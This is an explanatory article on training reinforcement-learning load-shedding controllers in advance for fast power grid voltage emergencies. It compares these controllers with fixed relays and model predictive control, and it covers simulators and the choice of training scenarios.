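# Training learned controllers in advance for power grid emergencies that unfold in seconds

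## Grid emergencies and learned control: the background

An electric power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through lines and transformers. Its operators plan for it to survive the loss of any single line or power plant. Sometimes a short circuit or the sudden loss of a plant sets off further failures, and a whole region can lose power within minutes or seconds. Emergency control tries to stop such a sequence quickly, for instance by disconnecting some customers so that the others keep their power. Since about 2000, engineers have tried applying reinforcement learning, which trains a computer program by trial and error, to this problem. Since about 2018, they have used it to train neural networks. The training takes hours to days, so it has to finish before the emergency begins.

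### Voltage, frequency and inertia

Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses joined by lines and transformers. A bus is a node, usually inside a substation, where lines, generators and loads (customers' demand) meet. Each bus has its own voltage. Nominal voltages run from hundreds of kilovolts on transmission lines down to 120 volts at an American wall socket, so engineers quote voltage in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value. For example, 475 kilovolts on a 500-kilovolt bus is 0.95 p.u.

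A grid's frequency is the number of cycles its alternating current completes per second, 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. It is nearly the same everywhere in one interconnected grid, and conventional generators all turn in step with it. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes frequency as a measure of the balance between supply and demand. When a large plant fails, customers go on drawing the same power, and the remaining generators make up the difference from the kinetic energy of their rotation, which slows them down. That stored energy is the grid's inertia. It can fill the gap for a few seconds, long enough for other plants to open their steam valves and raise output. In most of the United States, relays automatically disconnect customers if frequency still falls to 59.5 hertz, less than 1% below normal.

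Voltage is more local. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between sources and the magnetic fields of motors, transformers and lines without doing net work. Generators and capacitors supply the reactive power that motors consume. Reactive power travels poorly over long lines, so a shortage in one city lowers the voltage there even when the grid as a whole has spare generating capacity.

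A contingency is a fault or loss of equipment, described by its location, type and duration, such as a 0.1-second three-phase short circuit at a particular bus. Its effect depends on the operating condition, meaning the loads, generation, network layout and power flows just before it occurs. The same short circuit may be harmless on a mild morning but dangerous on a hot afternoon.

### Why a fault can lead to collapse within seconds

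A short circuit lowers the voltage around it until protective relays, which measure voltage and current and open circuit breakers, disconnect the faulted line. That often takes only two or three cycles, about 50 milliseconds or less. The larger danger is that the voltage dip can cause other equipment to disconnect. The *Whitepaper on Transient Voltage Response Criteria* (2022), from NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, describes several ways this can happen. Low voltage can stall the pumps that a power station needs for its own cooling and lubrication, which shuts the station down. Wind and solar plants may disconnect. Some line relays infer a short circuit from the ratio of voltage to current, so low voltage can make them open a healthy line. Each loss shifts more power flow onto the remaining equipment. If generators fall out of step with one another, they typically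 do so within about two seconds.

The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed at a similar speed on 28 April 2025, but this time the voltage was too high. Plants that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. In the timeline in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, the final sequence begins at 12:32:57, when 355 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar generation in Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the overvoltage. Disconnecting load tends to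 raise voltage, so a remedy for one kind of emergency can be ineffective or harmful in another.

### One delayed voltage recovery, step by step

Load shedding is much better suited to the opposite problem, delayed voltage recovery, in which voltage stays low for seconds after relays clear a fault. A well-recorded case began on 5 August 1997, when an aircraft accident short-circuited two 500-kilovolt lines in Southern California. Relays cleared the fault in two cycles, about 33 milliseconds. Voltage usually returns to normal within a second of a fault being cleared, as Steven Robles notes in a report on the phenomenon, but this time it took longer.

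The cause was residential air conditioners, whose motors have very little inertia. Undrill (2015), in *Reactive Power and Load Transient*, puts such a motor's stored rotational energy at about 0.05 seconds' worth of rated power. A deep voltage dip therefore stops the motor within tenths of a second. It does not restart when voltage recovers, and while stalled it draws about five times its normal current. In field tests that NERC cites, the motors stalled at supply voltages below 60% of normal. WECC (the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, NERC's regional counterpart for the western grid) describes tests for an Arizona utility in a report on motor models. Every air conditioner in those tests stalled, and most stayed stalled until their own overload protection cut them off. Newer units may stall more easily, which *Air Conditioning Stall Phenomenon Testing, Model Development, and Simulation*,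 from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes to the lower inertia of more efficient motors.

Thousands of stalled motors then draw extra reactive power, which holds the local voltage down. James and Kueck (2015), in *Commercial Building Motor Protection Response Report*, call this a vicious circle. At one 115-kilovolt substation in the 1997 event, NERC reports, voltage sank to about 0.75 p.u. and took 25 seconds to return to 1.0. It recovered because load disconnected on its own, as thermal switches and other controls on customers' equipment opened and 59 distribution circuits tripped. The grid lost roughly 3,500 MW of demand. Voltage then overshot because the remaining load was smaller than before the accident. Overshoot can cause capacitor banks to switch off and lock out, which leaves them unavailable when the air conditioners start again.

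Deliberately shedding load gives the same relief earlier and in a chosen amount. Opening the breaker on a feeder disconnects its stalled motors. Their reactive demand disappears at once, less current flows through the lines and transformers upstream, and voltage rises at that bus and its neighbours. If this happens soon enough, nearby power stations stay connected and larger industrial motors, which stall at around 0.7 p.u., keep running. However, every customer on the feeder loses power, including those without an air conditioner.

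It is less clear how often such an event is an emergency. The utility Southern California Edison logged 37 delayed recoveries in 2006. Berkeley Lab, which ran a research programme on them, concluded that they are common on local distribution systems but generally don't pose a significant threat to the transmission grid, though NERC adds that in some cases they can. Planners also disagree widely about how quickly voltage must recover. WECC requires it to reach 80% of its pre-fault level within 20 seconds, and New England's grid operator allows it to stay below 0.8 p.u. for up to 10 seconds. The main experiments on learned load shedding use a far stricter curve, which requires 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the fault's clearing, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. An eight-second recovery could pass in the western United States but would fail badly in those experiments, so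 part of their urgency comes from the criterion the researchers chose.

### The protection that exists now

Under-voltage load shedding (UVLS) is the standard automatic defence. A relay at a substation follows a fixed rule: if voltage stays below a threshold for a set time, disconnect a set amount of load. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, work from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Google, use these settings for comparison with their learned controller:

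| Voltage stays below | For | The relay disconnects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 p.u. | 0.33 s | 20% of the bus's pre-fault load |
| 0.80 p.u. | 0.5 s | 20% of the bus's pre-fault load |
| 0.90 p.u. | 1.5 s | 20% of the bus's pre-fault load |

Utilities often set their relays to act much more slowly. Chuck Mozina, a protection engineer and consultant to a relay manufacturer, writes in the trade magazine EE T&D that typical schemes trigger at 89 to 94% of normal voltage, and that WECC's guidelines give 3 to 10 seconds as the usual delay. The delay helps keep UVLS relays from blacking out customers unnecessarily when low voltage is due to a fault that another relay is about to clear. But Mozina concedes that where voltage decays in less than a second, UVLS may be too slow to prevent collapse.

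Utilities do not retune these relays from day to day. WECC's *Undervoltage Load Shedding* reproduces the British Columbia version of the North American standard, which does not require utilities to have an undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) programme. Those that have one must reassess it at least once every 60 months, or sooner if the planner judges that the grid has changed materially. The guidance also covers mistakes, such as a group of relays programmed to wait 60 cycles instead of 90.

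Some utilities use central schemes, which combine measurements from several places and send trip signals to several substations. Many of these schemes act only after signs of stress, such as heavy power imports, have armed them. Unlike a lone relay, a central scheme can coordinate trips across substations, but it depends on communications, and the failure of one component can disable it. Mozina warns that a scheme may arm too late if a fault clears slowly during a heat wave.

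Operators also respond to emergencies, alongside the automatic devices. PNNL's *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019) describes a control-room operator looking in a notebook or spreadsheet for the predefined scenario closest to the current one, then applying its remedy. This takes minutes. In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona grew over 11 minutes into a blackout affecting about 2.7 million customers, and the operators did not have enough time to understand it and act. In Spain in 2025, staff manually switched the shunt reactors that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E found that about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32, with no time left to connect the rest.

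### Why a fixed rule sheds too much, too late or in the wrong place

A UVLS relay measures only the voltage at its own bus. It cannot distinguish a voltage that will recover within the next second, perhaps because a neighbouring relay has just shed load, from one that will not, so it has to let its timer run while motors go on stalling. If voltage is still low when the next timer expires, the relay sheds another block, even if the previous one would have been enough given a little longer. It also sheds load where voltage is low, which may not be where shedding a megawatt helps most. Huang and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper that the effect of shedding varies with location and timing, and that this pattern changes with the operating condition and the fault, so no single group of settings can capture it.

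*Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from much the same team, gives an example on a simulated 39-bus network, a standard test system. Load is at 120% of its usual level, and a short circuit lasts 0.1 seconds at bus 3. Buses 4, 7 and 18 carry air-conditioner load and can shed it. The fixed relays disconnected 120 MW at bus 4, where the learned controller disconnected nothing, and about 15 MW more than the learned controller at bus 18. Although the relays shed more load overall, all three voltages were still too low three seconds after the fault cleared, while under the learned controller they met the required curve. This is one simulated case, picked to illustrate the difference, and relays that act alone are a weaker baseline than a well-designed central scheme would be. It does show that shedding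 load early in the right places can avoid shedding more later.

### What wind, solar and inverters change

Settings chosen years ahead suit a grid that changes slowly, and wind and solar power make the grid change faster. Wind and solar plants, like batteries, connect through inverters, electronic converters with no heavy rotor turning in step with the grid, so they reduce inertia as they displace conventional generators. Denholm and colleagues point out that they can also reduce the need for inertia, because electronics can respond to a frequency drop many times faster than a steam valve. Texas stayed reliable when wind reached a 58% share at one moment in 2019. For load shedding, voltage support is a more pressing issue than inertia. The 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues links inverter-connected plants to a weaker grid with limited reactive power during disturbances, and to further voltage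 loss if the plants disconnect. Settings and rules account for some of this. ENTSO-E reports that many renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, and so did not react to voltage. Rooftop panels may also switch off during a voltage dip, which suddenly increases demand on the grid. Because wind and solar output follows the weather, a fault may strike under many more operating conditions. Designers can forecast these conditions but cannot list them all, which is the main argument for a controller that adapts its action to what it measures.

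### Reinforcement learning, explained on load shedding

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation for the next. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. Huang and colleagues applied this framework to grid control in their 39-bus experiment.

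The state is the information the controller uses to choose an action. Here it consists of 11 measurements, covering voltages at and around the load buses and the fraction of load still connected at each of the three buses where load can be shed. One set of measurements doesn't show whether voltage is rising or falling, so the controller receives the last ten sets, 110 numbers covering about a second. It has no direct measurement of how many motors have stalled.

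The action is a choice, every 0.1 seconds, of whether to disconnect 20% of the original load at each of the three buses. With two options at each bus there are 2³ = 8 possible actions. The reward is a score for the step, which falls when voltages are below the required curve and falls again for every block of load shed. Training aims to maximise the total over the whole event,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

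where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of this sum, shedding load at once can be the better choice even though it lowers the immediate score.

The policy is the function that turns a state into an action. In this experiment it is a fairly small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network estimates the total future reward after each of the eight actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Before training, the network's weights and choices are random.

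To improve the policy's weights, the training program runs the policy in a simulator. Each scenario combines an operating condition, a contingency and a dynamic model of the grid. A rollout is one simulated run of a scenario with the policy in control. In a typical rollout, the grid runs normally for one second, then a short circuit lasting 0.08 seconds strikes bus 15. The policy then acts every tenth of a second while the simulator calculates how motors, generators and voltages respond. The program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring choices more likely and repeats the process over many rollouts. At first the policy sheds load at random, sometimes with no fault on the grid, but the adjustments gradually make this less likely.

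### Two meanings of "offline"

Power engineers call a study or calculation offline when they complete it before the equipment goes into use. Offline training in this sense means that the rollouts are over and the weights fixed before the controller helps run the grid. Unlike an operator's table of prepared remedies, the resulting pre-trained controller still responds to events. Its weights stay the same during an emergency, but it takes in new measurements every tenth of a second and may choose a different action each time.

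In machine learning, "offline reinforcement learning" usually has a narrower meaning: learning from a fixed set of recorded data, with no simulator or real system on which to try out actions. A load-shedding policy trained that way would have to learn from logs of past disturbances and of how relays and operators responded. Severe events are rare in such logs, and the logs cannot show what would have happened if a relay had shed load at another bus or half a second sooner. Huang and colleagues therefore train in simulation, which can produce as many extreme events as the training needs. The controllers in the load-shedding experiments are offline in the engineers' sense, but they are trained without recorded data.

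## Checking whether the controller must be trained in advance

A controller trained in advance has to operate in grid conditions that its designers could only forecast. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) briefly explain why they accept this drawback. Training is so much slower than an emergency that it has to take place hours to days ahead of operation, when nobody can know the operating condition or the fault. They therefore have to train the policy on a range of forecast conditions and possible faults, and it may perform poorly if the real ones fall far outside that range.

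The argument also assumes that the controller cannot learn on the live grid in the months before an emergency, and that no controller can calculate a good action during the emergency. If that calculation were fast enough, nobody would need a policy trained in advance, however long training takes.

### A time budget for one emergency

Before a disturbance can be remedied, instruments must measure the voltage, a controller must detect the problem and compute an action, a signal must travel to the equipment, breakers or converters must carry out the action, and the grid must respond. According to Huang and colleagues' 2020 load-shedding paper, short-term voltage events last 5 to 30 seconds, and less than half a second is available for each control action. Their controllers act every 0.1 seconds.

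*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) times the full response to the opposite problem, an overvoltage cascade like the one in Spain. In one simulated case on a 39-bus network, the loss of a load immediately lifts the voltage at a power plant above its relay's threshold. The relay will disconnect the plant if the voltage stays high for 0.16 seconds. The plants start absorbing more reactive power after 0.1 seconds, a delay that includes detection, communication and actuation. The voltage falls below the threshold at 0.13 seconds, 28 milliseconds before the relay would have tripped. Without the extra absorption, this plant and nine others disconnect. In 11 of 14 cases, another 20 to 80 milliseconds of delay brought back a trip that the faster response had prevented. The simulations leave out some effects that matter below about 0.1 seconds, such as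 the time a relay needs to take its measurement, so the exact margins are uncertain.

The table compares these figures with the computing times for load shedding on a 300-bus test network. MPC (model predictive control) solves an optimization problem each time it has to act.

| Part of the budget | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, communication and switching | 0.02 to 0.15 s for automatic devices, 30 s for manually switched reactors | Assumed by Albustami and colleagues |
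| Computing one action | 0.009 s for a trained policy, 0.79 s for MPC | Measured by Huang and colleagues |
| Grid response | About 0.03 s | The overvoltage case above |
| Deadline, overvoltage | 0.16 to 1 s | Relay delays in the same simulations |
| First deadline, delayed voltage recovery | 0.33 s to reach 0.8 p.u. | Recovery curve in the load-shedding experiments |

The computing times for load shedding do not include the time for communication or for breakers to operate. If a command to shed load took 0.15 seconds to trigger, send and carry out, like the slowest automatic device in the overvoltage simulations, about 0.18 seconds would remain before the first deadline for the computation and the rise in voltage. The assumed delay comes from different equipment, but the estimate shows how little time there is for computation.

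Detecting an emergency can also use up the time available to respond. *An Accurate and Fast Start-up Scheme for Power System Real-time Emergency Control* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats starting up quickly and correctly as the first step of emergency control. A late start leaves less time for the later steps, and a false start can disconnect customers unnecessarily. Human operators are far too slow to respond in time. According to PNNL's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021), some control-room tools described as "real time" run 5 to 15 minutes behind events. The laboratory's final report on the same project, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), says automation cuts response time from minutes to seconds.

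Some emergencies allow more time, as do looser recovery standards. In *Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control*, a talk to power engineers, Huang (2023) asks for a solution within 5 seconds for system-level emergency control, ten times the limit in the load-shedding paper. A controller that decided once a second would miss the strict curve's first two deadlines, but it could act about ten times under the looser standard of New England's operator, which allows 10 seconds for voltage to return to 0.8 p.u.

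### Training time against reaction time

The largest published training run in this line of work is for a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. In *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a load-shedding policy for this grid, which took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores. The policy acts every 0.1 seconds, so training took about four million times as long as one control step. Huang's talk earlier that year gave a training time of about two days for the same number of scenarios, which is still about 1.7 million times as long as one step.

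This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because nobody would retrain the policy at every step. A fairer comparison is between the training time and the length of a whole emergency. The Texas training took about 50,000 times as long as an eight-second emergency. Training for the much smaller 300-bus network took 9.5 hours with the team's standard algorithm, about 4,300 times as long as the same emergency.

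Making training that much faster would depend largely on speeding up the fault simulations, which take most of the time. The settings in the 2021 paper imply about 4.6 million simulated events, from 500 rounds of training with 256 trial versions of the policy per round and 36 scenarios per version. In 2020 the team reported that simulation takes more than 90% of the computing time on a large grid. If the share were exactly 90%, cutting simulation time to zero would make training only ten times faster.

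Researchers are speeding up both simulation and training. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cuts training time on the 300-bus load-shedding problem by adding a surrogate, a model that learns to imitate the simulator and needs less computation. *PowerZooJax* (2026) runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor (GPU) for five other power-system tasks, with the largest gains where the older software spent its time in numerical solvers. Faster training lets designers start later, with a better forecast. However, training for a particular fault could begin only after it struck, and air-conditioner motors stall within tenths of a second. Training a policy for the current grid within one control step, if it were possible, would in effect be another way of optimizing online.

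### Fixed rules, MPC and trained policies

A fixed under-voltage rule needs almost no computation, but in more than half of 170 simulated faults on the 300-bus network it failed to restore voltage as the recovery curve requires.

Model predictive control (MPC) works out what to do during the emergency. At each step it takes the latest measurements, uses a model of the grid to predict how voltages would respond to different sequences of load shedding, and chooses the best sequence. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation. The model includes the differential equations that describe how the grid changes over time, so the optimization problem grows with the size of the grid.

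Most of that searching happens in advance, while the policy is being trained. During the event, a computer passes the measurements through the neural network once to get an action, without simulating alternatives to compare them.

In their 2020 paper, Huang and colleagues report average computing times for the 300-bus network of 0.72 seconds for the policy and 63.31 seconds for MPC. Both are totals for an eight-second event with 80 decisions, according to the 2021 paper, which reports the same figures. The policy therefore needs 0.009 seconds per decision and MPC needs 0.79. If 0.72 seconds were the time for one action, the policy would exceed the half-second limit in the 2020 paper.

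MPC was about eight times too slow for a 0.1-second step, but only 1.6 times too slow for a 0.5-second step. If it also needed 0.15 seconds for detection, communication and switching, its first action would take effect 0.94 seconds after the fault cleared. By then the deadlines for 0.8 and 0.9 p.u. would have passed. It could not act again before the 1.5-second deadline for 0.95 p.u., and each action would use measurements almost a second old.

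The 2020 paper adds that the policy's speed lets operators verify its actions when necessary. An automatic check could fit into the 0.09 seconds left in each step, but a person could not approve each action in that time.

MPC made good decisions here, so the main argument against it is its speed. MPC and the policy scored similarly across the 170 test faults. In one test from the 2021 paper, with a 0.15-second short circuit at bus 26, MPC restored every voltage to the required level, while a policy trained with the standard algorithm failed at 11 buses. A second policy, which the team had adjusted to a forecast of the test conditions, did as well as MPC. However, the simulator could wait for MPC to finish each calculation, which a real grid would not do.

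The gap may widen on larger networks. The Texas controller chooses how much load to shed at 258 buses, and its developers left MPC out of the comparison because they could not solve the problem in a reasonable time on their computers. They do not report how long an attempt took, so this is weaker evidence than the 300-bus timings.

Huang and colleagues also criticize MPC for depending on an accurate model. The same criticism applies to their own method, because its policy learned in a simulator built from the same kind of model. An MPC controller can at least load an updated model when a line goes out of service. A pre-trained policy can react to the changed voltages, but its weights still reflect the networks it trained on.

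Engineers can also prepare actions in advance without reinforcement learning. Albustami and colleagues solve a linear program (an optimization with only linear relations) to find how much reactive power each plant should absorb after each listed event. On a 2,000-bus network this takes up to 128 seconds on one processor core, which is too slow during a cascade but easily fast enough beforehand. The method needs a scheme that recognises which event has occurred. When the researchers instead applied one common action to every event, some voltages on that network fell to 0.39 p.u. They also tested a simple rule in which each plant absorbs as much reactive power as it can 0.1 seconds after its own relay detects high voltage. No plant tripped within 30 seconds on either of the two networks they tried. When the delay was one second, some plants still tripped.

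Engineers must therefore do some of the computation in advance, but the short time available does not by itself justify using reinforcement learning. A trained policy is easier to justify when the listed events cannot cover the conditions that may arise and a fixed rule performs poorly, as it did in the load-shedding tests.

### Why the controller cannot learn on the live grid

A utility might avoid forecasting by letting the controller learn on the real grid over months or years. The controller would then not have to finish learning during an emergency, but this approach would fail for other reasons.

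The most obvious reason to train the controller in advance is that learning involves trying bad actions throughout training, because the training program keeps making random changes to the weights and retains those that score well. On the 300-bus network, a rollout receives a penalty of 10,000 points at every step in which any voltage is still below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after the fault cleared. In a simulator, the program learns from these penalties which actions to avoid. Getting the same information on a real grid would mean blacking out customers or risking a wider collapse. The Texas controller's developers cite security as their reason for training in simulation.

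Real emergencies are also too rare to supply the training data. Even at Southern California Edison's 2006 rate of 37 delayed recoveries a year, it would take about 125,000 years to collect the 4.6 million events used in the 300-bus training. The training algorithm uses data inefficiently, as its developers acknowledge, because simulated data is easy to generate. But a method that needed a thousandth as many events would still take about 125 years, and the grid would have changed greatly by then.

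Even if real faults were frequent, they would not support this kind of training well. The program compares many slightly different policies on the same set of faults to find out which changes help. A real fault happens once, under one operating condition, and only one policy can respond to it.

Some methods make exploration safer, for instance by blocking actions that would break a limit. They could reduce the danger, but emergencies would still be scarce. Huang and colleagues point out that most such work deals with safety during training, whereas a grid controller trained in simulation can fail there harmlessly, and the real danger comes after deployment.

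### Faster online planning in 2025 and 2026

The claim that MPC is too slow rests on timings from about 2020 for one algorithm on one test network, and optimization software has since become much faster. Gondosiswanto (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, cut the solving time per iteration by up to 94% by running the solver on a GPU and reusing the problem's structure, which stays the same from one step to the next. The same reduction would bring the 300-bus MPC from 0.79 seconds to about 0.05, which fits within a 0.1-second step. But 94% is the best result for a single iteration, and the tests used a distillation column and a heated plate. A grid with stalling motors and tripping relays could be a harder problem.

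Simulation is also becoming faster. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026) describes DynGridFM, a neural network that predicts how a grid will behave over the next ten seconds. The test grids have 4 to 48 conventional generators. A prediction takes about 3 to 5 milliseconds on a GPU, while a conventional simulator takes 3 to 5 seconds on one processor core. At DynGridFM's speed, a controller could check about 20 to 30 possible responses one after another within 0.1 seconds, and more if the GPU processed them in batches.

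That is still a small sample of the options. Even if each of the 46 substations in the 300-bus problem could only shed a block of load or leave it connected, a single step would have about 70 trillion combinations. An online search would need a way to propose good candidates, and a policy trained in advance could supply them. The fast simulator is also a neural network that needs training beforehand. It would have to be accurate for motors close to stalling, where a small error in voltage can change the outcome.

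Other researchers make online control faster by simplifying the model. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) uses a linear model fitted in advance to samples from the intact network. When a fault or line outage changes the network, the method treats the difference as part of an error term. *Physically Consistent SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) for Microgrid Identification* (2026) identifies equations for a small local grid offline from its response to small disturbances, then uses MPC online to regulate frequency. Both make the optimization easier, but their models come from milder conditions than an emergency controller has to handle.

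None of these results shows MPC solving the 300-bus load-shedding problem within its deadline, but they make it risky to assume that it never will. The claim that online optimization is too slow is now the weakest part of the timing argument, at least for networks of a few hundred buses. Even if that claim is wrong, engineers would still have to prepare a model, a solver or a learned simulator before the emergency.

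### Grid tasks that leave time to compute

Some voltage emergencies develop slowly enough for MPC today. *Emergency Control of Transmission Voltages by Coordinating DERs From Multiple Substations* (Escobar and Valverde, 2026) simulates one on a test network based on the Nordic grid. After a line fails, transformers with adjustable settings, called load tap changers, act to restore the voltage on the customers' side. This also restores customers' demand, which pulls the transmission voltage down further. The tap changers wait about 30 seconds before their first move and about 10 seconds between later ones. Eventually some generators reach a heating limit and reduce their reactive support. Without intervention, the simulated collapse takes about three minutes.

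Escobar and Valverde use MPC to set the tap changers and to request help from small generators, batteries and flexible loads, the "DERs" (distributed energy resources) of the title. Their controller sends a new request every few seconds. It uses a linear estimate of how each substation's actions affect the voltages, so the calculation is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The controller treats all the devices below each substation as a single source, so the size of the problem depends on the number of substations. New measurements correct the estimate's errors at every round. This works because the important changes take many seconds, but the same approximation would miss a motor that stalls in a fraction of a second.

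Congestion, in which too much power flows through a line, also usually leaves minutes to respond, because an overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag. Operators can change the output of power plants or switch lines in and out to redirect the flow, and a computer can search through these options while the overload develops. Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025), in *ExaModelsPower.jl*, found that GPUs also solved large steady-state problems of this kind up to a hundred times faster, though results varied for smaller problems and stricter accuracy. Local distribution networks can have even more time. The controller in *A Predictive Flexibility Aggregation Method for Low Voltage Distribution System Control* (2025) makes a new plan every 15 minutes and needs about 7.8 seconds to compute it. A trained policy may still help with such tasks, for instance by suggesting where to search first,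 but there is enough time to compute a response without one.

A single blackout can involve both kinds of task. In the 2011 blackout that began in Arizona, a computer would have had time to search for a response after the first line failed. But according to Huang, several later failures came less than five seconds apart.

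## Building the simulated grid and choosing the training scenarios

A policy trained in a simulator will learn the simulator's errors. If the simulated motors recover from a voltage dip that would stall real ones, training will favour a policy that sheds too little load. Designers therefore need a simulator that responds much as the real grid would. They also have to choose which faults and operating conditions to simulate, because they cannot simulate them all.

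### What the simulator computes

A grid simulator combines two kinds of equation. Differential equations describe things that take time to change, such as the speed of a generator or motor. Algebraic equations describe the network, where voltages and currents adjust almost at once. In compact form,

dx/dt = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u),

where x stands for the speeds, angles and other quantities that take time to change, y for the voltages at all the buses, and u for the controller's actions. The second equation says that the power flowing into each bus equals the power flowing out.

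Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, use a simple model of a single generator:

dδ/dt = ω

M dω/dt = Pm − Pe − Dω.

Here δ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid, ω is the difference between its speed and the normal speed, M is its inertia, and D is damping. Pm is the mechanical power from the turbine, and Pe is the electrical power the generator delivers. If Pe falls below Pm, the rotor speeds up.

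The network equations determine Pe. For a line with negligible losses and reactance X that connects buses with voltages V₁ and V₂, Pe is (V₁V₂/X) sin δ. A short circuit beside the generator brings V₁ close to zero, so the generator can deliver almost no power and accelerates until a relay clears the fault.

A rollout begins with a power-flow calculation, which finds the steady voltages for the chosen loads and generation. The simulator then advances the differential equations by a small time step, solves the network equations for the new voltages, and repeats. It models a fault as a short circuit in the network equations. A typical step is 5 milliseconds, so the simulator takes 20 steps between control actions and 1,600 in an eight-second event. On a grid with 3,000 buses, each step involves thousands of equations, which is why simulation takes up most of the training time.

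Relays and breakers need separate rules because they act suddenly. In an example from Odunlami and colleagues, a generator supplies a load through two parallel lines, one of which carries the power at first. When the current in that line exceeds a limit, a relay disconnects it and the power moves to the other line. Odunlami and colleagues argue that continuous equations alone are no longer enough for grids with many inverters, since switching can substantially change what happens next. Simulators can include such rules, but only for the relays the modellers know about, and with the settings they believe those relays have.

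### The available tools and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning requires a training program that can start, pause and reset the simulator. *Andes_gym* (Cui and Zhang, 2022) adds these functions to ANDES, an open-source simulator written in Python.

Cui and Zhang's test used a 14-bus network where the load changes suddenly by 60 MW and a policy adjusts five generators to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. With 20 decisions over five seconds, the frequency ended about 0.005 hertz from the target, compared with 0.014 hertz with 60 decisions. Cui and Zhang think the more frequent measurements mostly added irrelevant detail, so the policy needed more training to learn from them. All loads in this example draw constant power whatever the voltage, which may be acceptable for a frequency problem. But a policy trained on this grid couldn't learn about delayed voltage recovery, because the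 grid has no motors that can stall.

The load-shedding experiments first used the team's own environment, RLGC, which connects a Java simulator to Python training software. It suits small research networks. For the Texas grid, Huang and colleagues built GridPACK-Gym on GridPACK, a faster simulator that can use thousands of processor cores.

All these simulators save time by working with phasors, which represent each voltage and current as a 50- or 60-hertz wave whose size and timing change slowly. They usually also assume that the three phases are balanced. The phasor approach works well for rotors and motors, which respond over tenths of a second, but it leaves out changes within a single cycle (about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz), during which an inverter may already have limited its current or disconnected. Electromagnetic transient simulation computes the wave itself, in steps of perhaps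 50 microseconds. It takes about a hundred times as many steps for the same event, so it is hard to use for training that needs millions of events. Phasor simulators therefore use simplified inverter models in place of each manufacturer's control software.

Some inverter problems are slow enough for a phasor simulator to capture but depend on details it may leave out. About half an hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage began to oscillate at 0.63 hertz, or once every 1.6 seconds. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel traced the oscillation to unstable converter controls in one area of southern Spain. A phasor simulator's time step is short enough to simulate it, but a standard model of a well-tuned plant would not have produced it.

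### How the Texas project chose its scenarios

Huang and colleagues created 1,440 hourly operating conditions covering two summer months, with wind and solar output based on historical data. They then reduced these to 100 for training, using a method from *Smart sampling for reduced and representative power system scenario selection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021).

The method is a form of Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 100 cases, ordinary Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each variable, such as total load or the output of a wind farm, into 100 bands that are equally likely to occur. It takes one value from each band and then combines the values of the different variables, so the cases cover every variable from its lowest values to its highest. Choosing 100 hours at random would have a 37% chance of missing the windiest 1%.

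Combining values freely could produce impossible cases, such as a power plant that is switched off but generating 300 MW. The hierarchical version preserves such dependencies, accounting for which plants are running as well as how much they produce. It also works with distributions of any shape, so load and wind output do not have to follow a bell curve.

The team chose fault locations partly by critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the grid loses stability. Engineers can find it by simulating longer and longer faults at a bus until generators fall out of step. The generator equation above shows what it depends on. Suppose a fault reduces Pe to zero, damping is negligible, and the rotor can advance by an angle Δ during the fault and still recover. The critical clearing time is then

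t = √(2MΔ/Pm).

On a 60-hertz grid, a generator's rotor might store as much energy as the generator produces in three seconds at its rated power. If the generator runs at 80% of its rating over a line that could carry twice that output, the critical clearing time is about 0.19 seconds. Halving the inertia reduces it to 0.13 seconds. An otherwise harmless fault can therefore be dangerous when few conventional plants are running.

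Huang and colleagues calculated this time for every high-voltage bus, then selected buses with both severe and ordinary faults from across the grid. They drew fault durations from a range of 3 to 25 cycles, or 0.05 to 0.42 seconds, which covers both normal clearing and cases where the first relay or breaker fails. Combining 140 fault buses with the 100 operating conditions gave 14,000 training scenarios, a total that allows only one fault duration per combination.

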